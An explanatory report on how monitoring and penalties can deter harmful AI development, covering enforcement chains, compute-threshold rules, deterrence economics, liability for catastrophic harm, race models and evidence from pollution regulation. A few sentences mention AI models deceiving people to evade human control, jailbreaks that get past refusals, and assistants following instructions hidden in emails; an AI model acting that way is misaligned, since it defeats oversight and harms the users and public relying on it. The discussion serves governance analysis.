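# Monitoring and Sanctions as a Way to Limit Harmful AI Development and Use

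## What are monitoring and sanctions, and why add them to technical safeguards?

In artificial intelligence (AI), monitoring means collecting information about how people develop or use AI systems to find out whether they are following a rule. A sanction is a penalty that someone with authority imposes for breaking the rule, such as a fine, an order to stop, loss of access to a market, a ban from a service or prosecution. Monitoring and sanctions control an activity from the outside, and tax offices and banking supervisors have long used them.

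The harms at issue range from fake sexual images of real people to mass casualties. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the gravest possibilities: an AI model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, one that can mount catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deceiving people.

Developers try to limit such harms with technical safeguards, which are measures in or around an AI system that make harm harder to cause. For example, they train a model to refuse certain requests, filter what it produces, or test it in an environment cut off from the internet. Monitoring and sanctions act on the people and organisations around the system, whom the threat of penalties can deter, rather than on the system itself.

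### The chain from rule to sanction

A scheme of this kind needs five elements: a rule, an observation of conduct, attribution of that conduct to a particular person or organisation, a decision that the conduct broke the rule, and a sanction. A hypothetical case shows how each can fail. Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator before they train any model (set its parameters through a long calculation on data) using more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power, or compute. A company starts such a training run without notifying anyone.

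Without the law, the company has done nothing wrong and the regulator has no grounds to question it. Even with the law, someone has to monitor the company, because authorities can only punish a breach they know about, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. A satellite image may reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are calculating.

Attribution is difficult because most AI development runs on chips that developers rent remotely from cloud companies. The regulator may learn that a huge job ran in a certain building and still not know whose it was. A know-your-customer check addresses this by having the cloud company establish who the customer is and what they intend to do with the chips before renting them out.

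Someone then has to decide whether the company broke the limit, and the company may reply that its training run stayed under it. The answer can depend on whether to count operations repeated after a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or the compute used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list both as questions with several defensible answers. A regulator without the expertise to settle them depends on the industry for advice, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that this dependence can end in capture, where the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

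The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2025. But the European Commission could fine those providers only from 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). During the year without this sanction, a provider may well have complied because it expected fines later, but one that waited risked no fine from the Commission.

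A larger fine does not make up for a failure at an earlier step of enforcement. The deterrent effect on a company is roughly the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability, and that probability is zero if nobody can observe the training run.

### Prevention and deterrence

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) sorts legal controls by when they take effect. A town can fence in a reservoir to keep people from polluting it, which is prevention because it makes the act hard or impossible. The town can instead fine polluters, which is deterrence because it leaves the act possible but makes it unattractive. Authorities can impose a fine for the act alone, as when an inspector fines a hotel for lacking sprinklers although no fire has broken out, or only after someone has suffered harm.

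Like a fence, an AI output filter is meant to stop harm before it happens. A legal requirement that developers obtain a licence before releasing a model has the same purpose. Anderljung and colleagues contrast licensing with ordinary enforcement, which penalises a breach after the fact. Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* notes that China already licenses models before deployment, partly to make sure that they comply with its censorship.

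In Shavell's analysis, the better method depends partly on who knows more about the danger. When the state knows less than the people it regulates, intervening after harm occurs is attractive, because the harm is evidence that the act was dangerous. AI developers know much more about their models than regulators do, which favors waiting. But a sanction deters little when the culprit is hard to identify or too poor to pay, and Shavell prefers prevention in those cases. No AI company could pay for the damage from an epidemic, for example. A middle course is to penalize risky acts, such as releasing a model without testing it. The penalty can be far smaller than the possible damage and still deter, and the authorities need not wait for a disaster. They do need to know which acts are risky and who is committing them, and monitoring provides that information.

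Technical safeguards are not enough on their own because they can fail. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past a model's refusals. Attackers hide instructions in emails that an AI assistant reads and may follow. Anderljung and colleagues described both problems in 2023 and called reliable control over the behaviour of powerful models largely unsolved. Whether a request is harmful can also depend on context. A marketing department and a propagandist may both ask for persuasive copy, and a filter strict enough to stop the propagandist also hinders the marketer. A sanction can penalise the propagandist without restricting the marketer, provided that someone can identify him.

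A developer can also leave out safeguards to save time. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes rival companies and countries under pressure to test less so they can deploy before their competitors. Each might prefer to test more, but none can check whether the others are being equally careful. Monitoring therefore helps even well-meaning firms, because a company gives up less by testing thoroughly if it knows its rivals are doing the same.

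Penalties usually come after the harm, and some harm is permanent. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Punishing the leaker would not have removed the copies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the same reasoning to models that could cause a catastrophe. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, and a government that deleted such a model might be unable to prove to other governments that no copy survived. Penalties are therefore a poor substitute for never training such models.

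The law can also combine sanctions with technical safeguards by penalising the absence of a safeguard. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, describes an EU ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, and general image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it, such as refusal training or output filtering. The threat of a fine gives providers a reason to add these safeguards.

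### Whom a scheme can watch and penalise

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are the obvious targets for monitoring and sanctions. There are few of them; Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. They also have assets, customers and reputations to lose, and they hold most of the information a regulator would want.

Governments can also monitor and sanction AI developers through the firms that supply their computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that can be counted, and whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that several steps in making advanced AI chips have fewer than three suppliers, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the large data centres outside China that can train large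 models. A government can therefore require a handful of firms to report on their customers or to cut a customer off, and can penalise firms that fail to report.

There are far more users than developers, and the company that runs a model for them is usually best placed to notice misuse. It can close an account or report the case to the police. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, with no company running it for them. Enforcing rules through these users' hardware would mean surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit rejects as ethically unacceptable. Shavit's proposal therefore covers only the large-scale training that produces the most advanced models.

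States are the hardest to monitor and sanction because no regulator stands above them. Shavit models the party under inspection, whether a company or a government, as a "covert adversary," which may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Rival states do sometimes accept inspection. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties because it gained the same certainty about American missiles. For states that refuse, Barnett mentions diplomatic and economic pressure and the threat of force. Barnett also lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. A lack of deterrence and enforcement is on that list, but Barnett considers it one of only four that governments could readily reverse.

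### Rules for models, uses and companies

A legislator also has to choose what a rule applies to, which determines what monitors can see. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare three options, using American bills as examples.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. (A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.) Such a rule gives regulators information about individual training runs and models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its weakness appeared within weeks of the veto. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it computes, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not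 have covered it. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering. Basing the rule on dangerous abilities instead would give developers a reason not to look for them.

A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have regulated uses of AI by requiring businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods. This approach covers how a bank or an employer treats people. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Another limit of regulating use is that the firm using a model cannot detect a tendency to deceive that arose during training.

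They prefer rules that apply to companies, for instance to any that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. An inspector could then examine practices that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company guards its algorithms against theft, whether it vets staff who could sabotage its systems, and what it does with a model in-house before release. A company might split itself up to stay under the limit, but courts already know how to disregard such arrangements, and the attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

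Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a more serious gap, which is that rules for big spenders will miss many of the people who matter if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. The choice of rules therefore depends on where one expects the danger to arise. Company-based rules suit a world in which a few known firms hold the most dangerous systems. Barnett worries about actors whom nobody has identified yet, so he would base rules on the chips and the size of the training run, whoever owns them. Even that becomes harder each year, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually, according to estimates Barnett cites. A law could also combine the two approaches by imposing company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold.

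### From voluntary pledges to binding law

Proposals for government monitoring of AI predate ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposed that governments systematically measure the abilities and effects of AI systems, on the grounds that governments lacked the information to govern them. Shavit's March 2023 paper sketched a technical scheme for enforcement. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, developers would keep records that explain the snapshots, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock of them.

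*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023, with 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It set out three building blocks that much of the later debate takes for granted: a process for setting safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. It described increasingly strict ways to secure compliance: voluntary certification, then an authority that could name offenders publicly, fine them or shut them out of the market, and finally licensing, for the riskiest activities only. It said licensing might be excessive for the systems of the day, and warned that hasty regulation could entrench the largest firms. These judgements concerned the models of mid-2023, which cost tens of millions of dollars to create; by 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote of costs in the hundreds of millions or billions.

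Governments first relied on voluntary commitments from companies. In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and eight more joined in September. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The first round applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The pledges set rules but carried no legal sanction. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government of the largest training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

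Binding law has since advanced further in the EU than at the federal level in the United States. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November 2026, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The US federal government still relies mostly on voluntary arrangements, and the bills in Congress that would replace them have not become law. State obligations are firmer, according to Tam in *United States*, with California's law in force since January 2026 and New York's due to follow in January 2027.

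## When does the threat of a penalty change what a developer does?

Most answers start from an economic theory of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) proposed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending the same time and money lawfully. Offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. The theory covers tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it extends easily to a company deciding whether to skip a safety test.

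### The basic condition

Suppose that a company would earn Y by breaking a rule, and that the authorities catch and penalise it with probability p, at a cost to the company of F. Becker writes the expected benefit as p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U is the satisfaction that a sum of money brings. If the company cares only about its average profit, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, this simplifies to Y − p × F. Now suppose it would have earned X by complying. The breach pays only if Y − p × F is greater than X. Writing G for the gain, Y − X, breaking the rule does not pay when

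p × F > G

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. F covers everything the company loses once the authorities act, including the fine, legal costs and lost customers.

The probability p is smaller than it may look, because the regulator has to succeed at several steps. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. A regulator might have a 60% chance of noticing a skipped safety test, a 70% chance of proving the breach if it notices, and a 50% chance of making the penalty survive an appeal. Multiplied together, these give a p of only 21%.

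### A hypothetical example

A company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion might gain $0.5 billion by skipping a safety step, perhaps because it can release a model a few weeks earlier. If p, the probability of being penalized, is 0.2, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion to make skipping the step unprofitable on average. If the authorities also confiscated the gain, the fine would only have to exceed $2 billion.

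Many laws cap fines. A cap of 3% of turnover, the figure in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would limit the fine here to $1.5 billion. A fine of that size would deter the company only if p exceeds one third. A cap of $1 million would not deter it at any value of p, because the company would keep $499 million of its gain even if it were certain to be fined.

A regulator could instead order the company to stop selling. Turnover of $50 billion a year is about $137 million a day, so an 18-day stop would cost about $2.5 billion in revenue, which matches the penalty required. Profit would fall by less during the stop, because the company would save some costs, such as electricity and rented chips for answering customers' requests, though it would still pay salaries, rent and interest. If the savings came to 40% of revenue, the 18 days would cost it about $1.5 billion, and the stop would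 have to last about a month to cost $2.5 billion. The loss also depends on how many customers merely postpone their purchases and how many move to a rival for good.

The formula suggests that catching few offenders and punishing them very hard is a cheap way to enforce a rule. Monitoring costs money, while a fine costs society little because it only transfers money. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, halving p and doubling F leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves on police and courts. Repeating this step saves more each time, so the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Becker thinks this may help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

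A legal cap on fines rules out that policy for AI developers. Once the fine reaches $1.5 billion, the regulator in the example can strengthen deterrence only by raising p, which means paying for inspectors, audits and technical staff.

### Certainty, severity and speed

Research on crime has found that raising the probability of being caught deters more than raising the penalty, whereas in the simple formula doubling either has the same effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 review by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. Nagin has since stated the point more narrowly, saying that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of whatever follows it.

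He bases his view of severity on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for people with felony records who committed gun crimes, and the threat had no apparent effect on gun homicides. Two studies looked at young people reaching the age at which they are tried in adult courts. Offending in Florida did not drop noticeably at 18, and in a national survey, young men who reached adult-court age put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher but did not clearly change their behaviour. California's law imposing very long sentences for a third serious offence reduced arrests by about 20% among people who already had two such convictions, but the imprisonment probably cost far more than the benefit was worth. The strongest result came from a randomised trial in which many people who owed court-ordered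 fines paid them when faced with an imminent and near-certain, but short, spell in jail.

Nagin concludes that severity has diminishing returns, since a short prison sentence deters much more than none but lengthening an already long one adds little. He also notes that certain punishment deters only if it is unpleasant enough. A regulator that caught every breach by the company in the example and fined it $1 million each time would still fail to deter it.

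It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI companies, because the studies concern individuals, many of them young or with criminal records, and the punishment is prison. A large company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate its exposure, so it may act more like Becker's calculating offender and respond to the size of a fine as well as the chance of being fined. Becker attributes the stronger effect of certainty to a taste for risk. People who like risk respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to a change in its severity, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. A start-up whose investors hope for one huge success may behave more like someone who likes risk than an established software company does.

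One of Nagin's explanations for why certain punishment deters does apply to companies. Someone who is arrested can lose the respect of friends and family and their standing at work, whatever sentence follows. A developer could likewise lose customers and staff if a regulator publicly found that it had skipped its safety tests, and no law caps that loss. A modest fine can therefore deter more than its size suggests, provided that the regulator publishes its findings and customers care about them.

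The speed of punishment may matter too. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, interprets the research as ranking speed second in importance, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious because few researchers have managed to measure its effect, but he accepts that anyone who owes a fine benefits from paying later. Suppose the company in the example can earn 10% a year on its money and delays a $1.5 billion fine for five years through appeals. The fine then costs it the equivalent of about $0.93 billion at the time of the breach, and the probability of being fined needed to deter it rises from 33% to 54%.

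### Harm that exceeds what a company can pay

Besides the penalties for skipping a safety step discussed so far, the law can also make a developer pay for the harm it causes. An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to write detailed safety rules in advance, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. As *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. An electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on others.

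In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The best level for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the party weighs the cost of care against its expected payment, and it cannot pay more than its assets. If its assets are below a certain level, it takes no care.

A hypothetical AI developer owns $400 billion, and its model has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. A $1 billion safety measure would cut that chance to 0.2%. The measure would save society an expected $10 billion, ten times what it costs. It would save the developer only $0.4 billion, 0.1% of the $400 billion it could lose, so a developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

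Whether the penalty changes the developer's decision depends on the legal standard. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing. If the safety measure counts as proper care, buying it removes the entire expected liability of $1.2 billion (0.3% of $400 billion), so the developer has a reason to spend the $1 billion. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule leads parties to take the right level of care even when their assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. But careful developers don't pay for the danger that remains, so they may go ahead with projects that are too risky to undertake at all.

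Shavell reviews several remedies, all imperfect. The law could require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude companies that can pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. The later *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) repeats this objection. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the expected harm through its premiums. It improves safety if insurers can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, it reduces safety, because a fully insured company pays nothing more when it causes harm. Extending liability to a parent company or major shareholder helps when that party has assets of its own and can control what the developer does. Criminal penalties deter people who would risk their company's money but not their own freedom. Fines for skipping a precaution, the middle course described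 earlier, avoid the problem of limited assets because they can be small enough for the company to pay.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to keep liability at the centre of AI policy and fix it so that it can deal with catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that developers pay part of that liability earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. The court would then add punitive damages (a sum beyond the victim's actual loss) to reflect the risk the developer took.

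Suppose, as a simplified example, that a certain kind of failure usually causes $20 million of damage, but that for every 1,000 such incidents one would expect a single catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Each incident then carries an expected $1 billion of catastrophic harm, for which no court could ever collect damages after the catastrophe. A developer responsible for one incident would therefore pay $20 million to the victims and another $1 billion in punitive damages. The prospect of paying this would give the developer a reason to prevent this kind of failure long before any catastrophe.

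American law does not yet allow this. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, identifies two obstacles in the rules on punitive damages. Courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on harm that might have happened but did not. Weil thinks judges could change both rules but considers legislation more likely. Developers would also know in advance what to expect under a statute, whereas courts can only rule on cases as they arrive.

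Weil also wants strict liability for some AI harms. Under the usual negligence standard, a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. This is hard to do for systems that even their makers don't fully understand, and declining to build the system does not count as a precaution. Weil's proposal is in tension with Shavell's finding that companies with limited assets have a stronger reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. But that finding assumes that courts know what proper care is. Nobody has settled that yet for advanced AI, which favours strict liability for now.

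The damages formula requires someone to estimate the odds of an event that has never occurred, and the award changes in proportion to the estimate. If an incident had a one in two chance of becoming the trillion-dollar catastrophe, the award would be $500 billion, which the company with $400 billion could not pay. Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. In a discussion below his summary, Weil agrees that this could happen, and he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

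Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that penalising near misses will not work for a catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by smaller incidents, because there will be no near misses to penalise. He adds that government officials respond more to political pressure than to damages, so liability would lose much of its force if states took over the leading laboratories. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees with them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem of risks that developers impose on others. His concession about near misses, however, makes rules about conduct the more promising tool for catastrophes that come without warning.

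### Developers who underestimate the risk

A penalty deters a company only to the extent that its managers expect to incur it. If they sincerely believe a catastrophe is ten times less likely than it is, they will underestimate the company's expected liability by the same factor and spend too little on safety, even if the company could pay every claim.

Fines for skipping a precaution are less vulnerable to this error. A developer that considers its model harmless still loses money if an inspector finds that it never ran the required tests. The threat of a fine then depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be caught, and it can be wrong about that too. A regulator that catches half of all breaches without developers knowing about it will deter less than one that catches a third and tells every developer.

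Weil proposes compulsory insurance to counter overconfidence, with the required cover rising as models become more dangerous. A developer could train or release a model only after an insurer agreed to sell it an affordable policy, so a second, more cautious party would also judge the risk. Shavell's condition applies to insurers too. They have to be able to see how careful the developer is, so they would need much the same access to tests and internal records as a regulator. They also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so they could be too cautious or not cautious enough.

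### Companies that can leave

A company can sometimes avoid a rule by withdrawing from the country that made it. This limits how large penalties can usefully be. Regulators make mistakes, so if penalties are too large, even an honest company might leave to avoid the risk of being fined.

Let M be the company's profit from selling in the country, and q the probability that the regulator penalises it even though it obeys the rule. If it stays and complies, it can expect M − q × F. If it stays and cheats, it can expect M + G − p × F. If it leaves, it loses M but keeps G, because it can skip the safety step without risking a fine. Complying beats cheating when F is greater than G ÷ (p − q), and it beats leaving when F is less than (M − G) ÷ q, so the company stays and complies only if F is between those two limits.

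In the running example, G is $0.5 billion and p is 0.2. If there is also a 2% chance of a wrongful penalty, the fine has to exceed about $2.8 billion to make the company comply. This is slightly more than before, because the risk of being punished anyway makes complying less attractive. The fine also has an upper limit, above which the company would leave the market rather than comply. In a large market that brings the company $2 billion in profit, that limit is $75 billion, so the regulator has a wide range of fines to choose from. In a smaller market that brings in $550 million, the limit is $2.5 billion, which is below the minimum needed for compliance, so no fine will make the company stay and comply.

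A small country therefore can't solve the problem with larger fines, but better monitoring can help. Raising p lowers the lower limit, and reducing q both lowers the lower limit and raises the upper one. In the small market, cutting wrongful penalties from 2% to 1% would create a range of workable fines from about $2.6 billion to $5 billion. Countries can also act together, since a company willing to leave one small market may not be willing to leave twenty.

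A foreign developer can still be legally liable for injuring people in a country it has left, although the calculation assumes that leaving puts it beyond reach. Weil points out that collecting damages is difficult if the developer has few assets in that country, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

### Races between developers

The examples above treat G, the gain from skipping a safety step, as a fixed sum. In a race for a dominant position, G also includes the value of a better chance of winning. If skipping the step raises the hypothetical company's chance of capturing a $200 billion market by five percentage points, G grows from $0.5 billion to $10.5 billion. At p = 0.2, the penalty would then have to exceed $52.5 billion, which is more than the company's turnover.

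*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models such a race mathematically. Two developers compete over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which take money and time, or skips them and advances s times as fast. Both earn a little each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A developer who skipped precautions has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

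The table shows one developer's average payoff per round when s is 1.5 and r is 0.6. Finishing sooner raises this average. The unit is the prize divided by the normal number of rounds, and the table leaves out the small earnings and costs along the way.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer skips them | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Yet each gets only 0.3 if both skip them, compared with 0.5 if both take them. Good intentions are not enough to solve this problem, because a developer that takes precautions gets nothing if its rival skips them.

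Only some races have this structure. Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 in this case. Han and colleagues also model a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well, and there careful conduct prevails only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Above that level, the danger is so great that developers take precautions without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they skip precautions although all would be better off taking them. Below 0.33, the added speed is worth the risk, so developers as a group do better by skipping precautions.

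A further version of the model includes developers who always take precautions and punish a rival for skipping them by slowing it down in the following rounds. In practice, this could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the punisher. In the middle range, punishment reduces unsafe conduct considerably, especially when it slows the punisher little and the rival a lot. Even punishment that greatly slows the punisher works if it stops the rival completely. The improvement is not always stable, because careful developers who never punish do just as well once the unsafe ones have gone. As these non-punishers become more common, unsafe conduct can return, a weakness that a permanent regulator would not have.

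When the risk is below 0.33, effective punishment does harm by suppressing fast development that would have benefited the group, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards for careful developers, such as shared knowledge or staff, never had this effect in their model, but at middle levels of risk they usually reduced unsafe conduct less than punishment did. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once there is good evidence that it is high.

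Their results suggest that an order to halt a training run or delay a release may deter a leading company better than a fine. *To regulate or not*, the original 2019 version of the model, already included a chance in every round that an unsafe developer is discovered. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions hold if a discovered developer loses its earnings for that round. With their figures, those earnings are at most 4, while the prize for winning the race is 10,000. A developer that may win is therefore hardly affected by losing a round's earnings, but being slowed down does matter to it.

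Later research examines how to punish unsafe conduct without over-regulating. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a setting in which developers can promise each other to take precautions, and only those who break the promise are punished. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, such sanctions greatly reduce unsafe conduct in the middle range without suppressing useful risk-taking. This gives some support to laws that make companies keep their published safety commitments, although a company may respond by promising very little.

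All these results come from equations with assumed payoffs, in which a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. Han and colleagues judge whether risk-taking is desirable only by what the developers earn. If a failed AI system could injure millions of people outside the industry, precautions would become worthwhile at a risk level well below 0.33, and much of what the model counts as over-regulation would be justified.

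## Have monitoring and penalties reduced harm in other industries?

The best evidence comes from pollution control, because regulators can measure what leaves a pipe or chimney and researchers can compare factories under different rules. Some of the studies are randomised trials, which are rare in research on regulation. Their results vary widely depending on who does the monitoring and what happens after a breach.

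### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries a company hires and pays the auditor who checks it, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to remove this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting factories there had to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

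The researchers worked with the state regulator and studied all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system that ran for two years. Each of these plants had to use an auditor picked at random, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came close to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

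Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

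Six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new system also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others, mostly because they released less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

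Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of roughly $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that the effect could fade if the engineers who repeat the measurements begin to collude with auditors.

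An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, pay it from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat some of the auditor's tests. Rotating auditors every year would suit AI less, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings, such as financial auditing. The regulator would also have to be willing to act on honest reports, as the behaviour of the moderately dirty plants in Gujarat shows.

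### Why extra inspections did little

The same researchers also tested whether more frequent visits by the regulator's own inspectors would help. The trial covered 960 industrial plants in Gujarat between 2009 and 2011, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. In their 2018 paper of the same name, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

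The programme was a success by the usual administrative measures. An earlier version of the paper, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), found that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, the plants that emitted at least five times the limit and received serious penalties. The average inspection therefore cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the comparison group.

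The regulator was already targeting the plants it expected to pollute most. When it could choose where to inspect, it might visit these plants ten times a year, while it visited half of all plants less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model of the regulator's decisions to estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and the model implies that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

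The extra visits raised the chance of being inspected but did little to change the chance of severe punishment. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it judged its work by the number of inspections it carried out or documents it received. When there are only a handful of frontier developers, choosing which to visit is easier than choosing what to examine inside each company. A regulator that spends its time on routine paperwork may never look at the training run or internal use of a model that poses the greatest danger.

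### How one fine affects other companies

A fine may deter companies other than the one that pays it. Shimshack and Ward (2005) measured this effect in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, using records from 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their water pollution every month to one of 23 authorities. Over that period, the authorities recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

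In the year after a mill was fined, violations in the state fell by about two thirds. Nearly all of this drop came from mills changing what they expected of the regulator, and mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. The effect on other mills faded to about 27% in the second year. The size of a fine mattered less than whether one was issued, since a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine.

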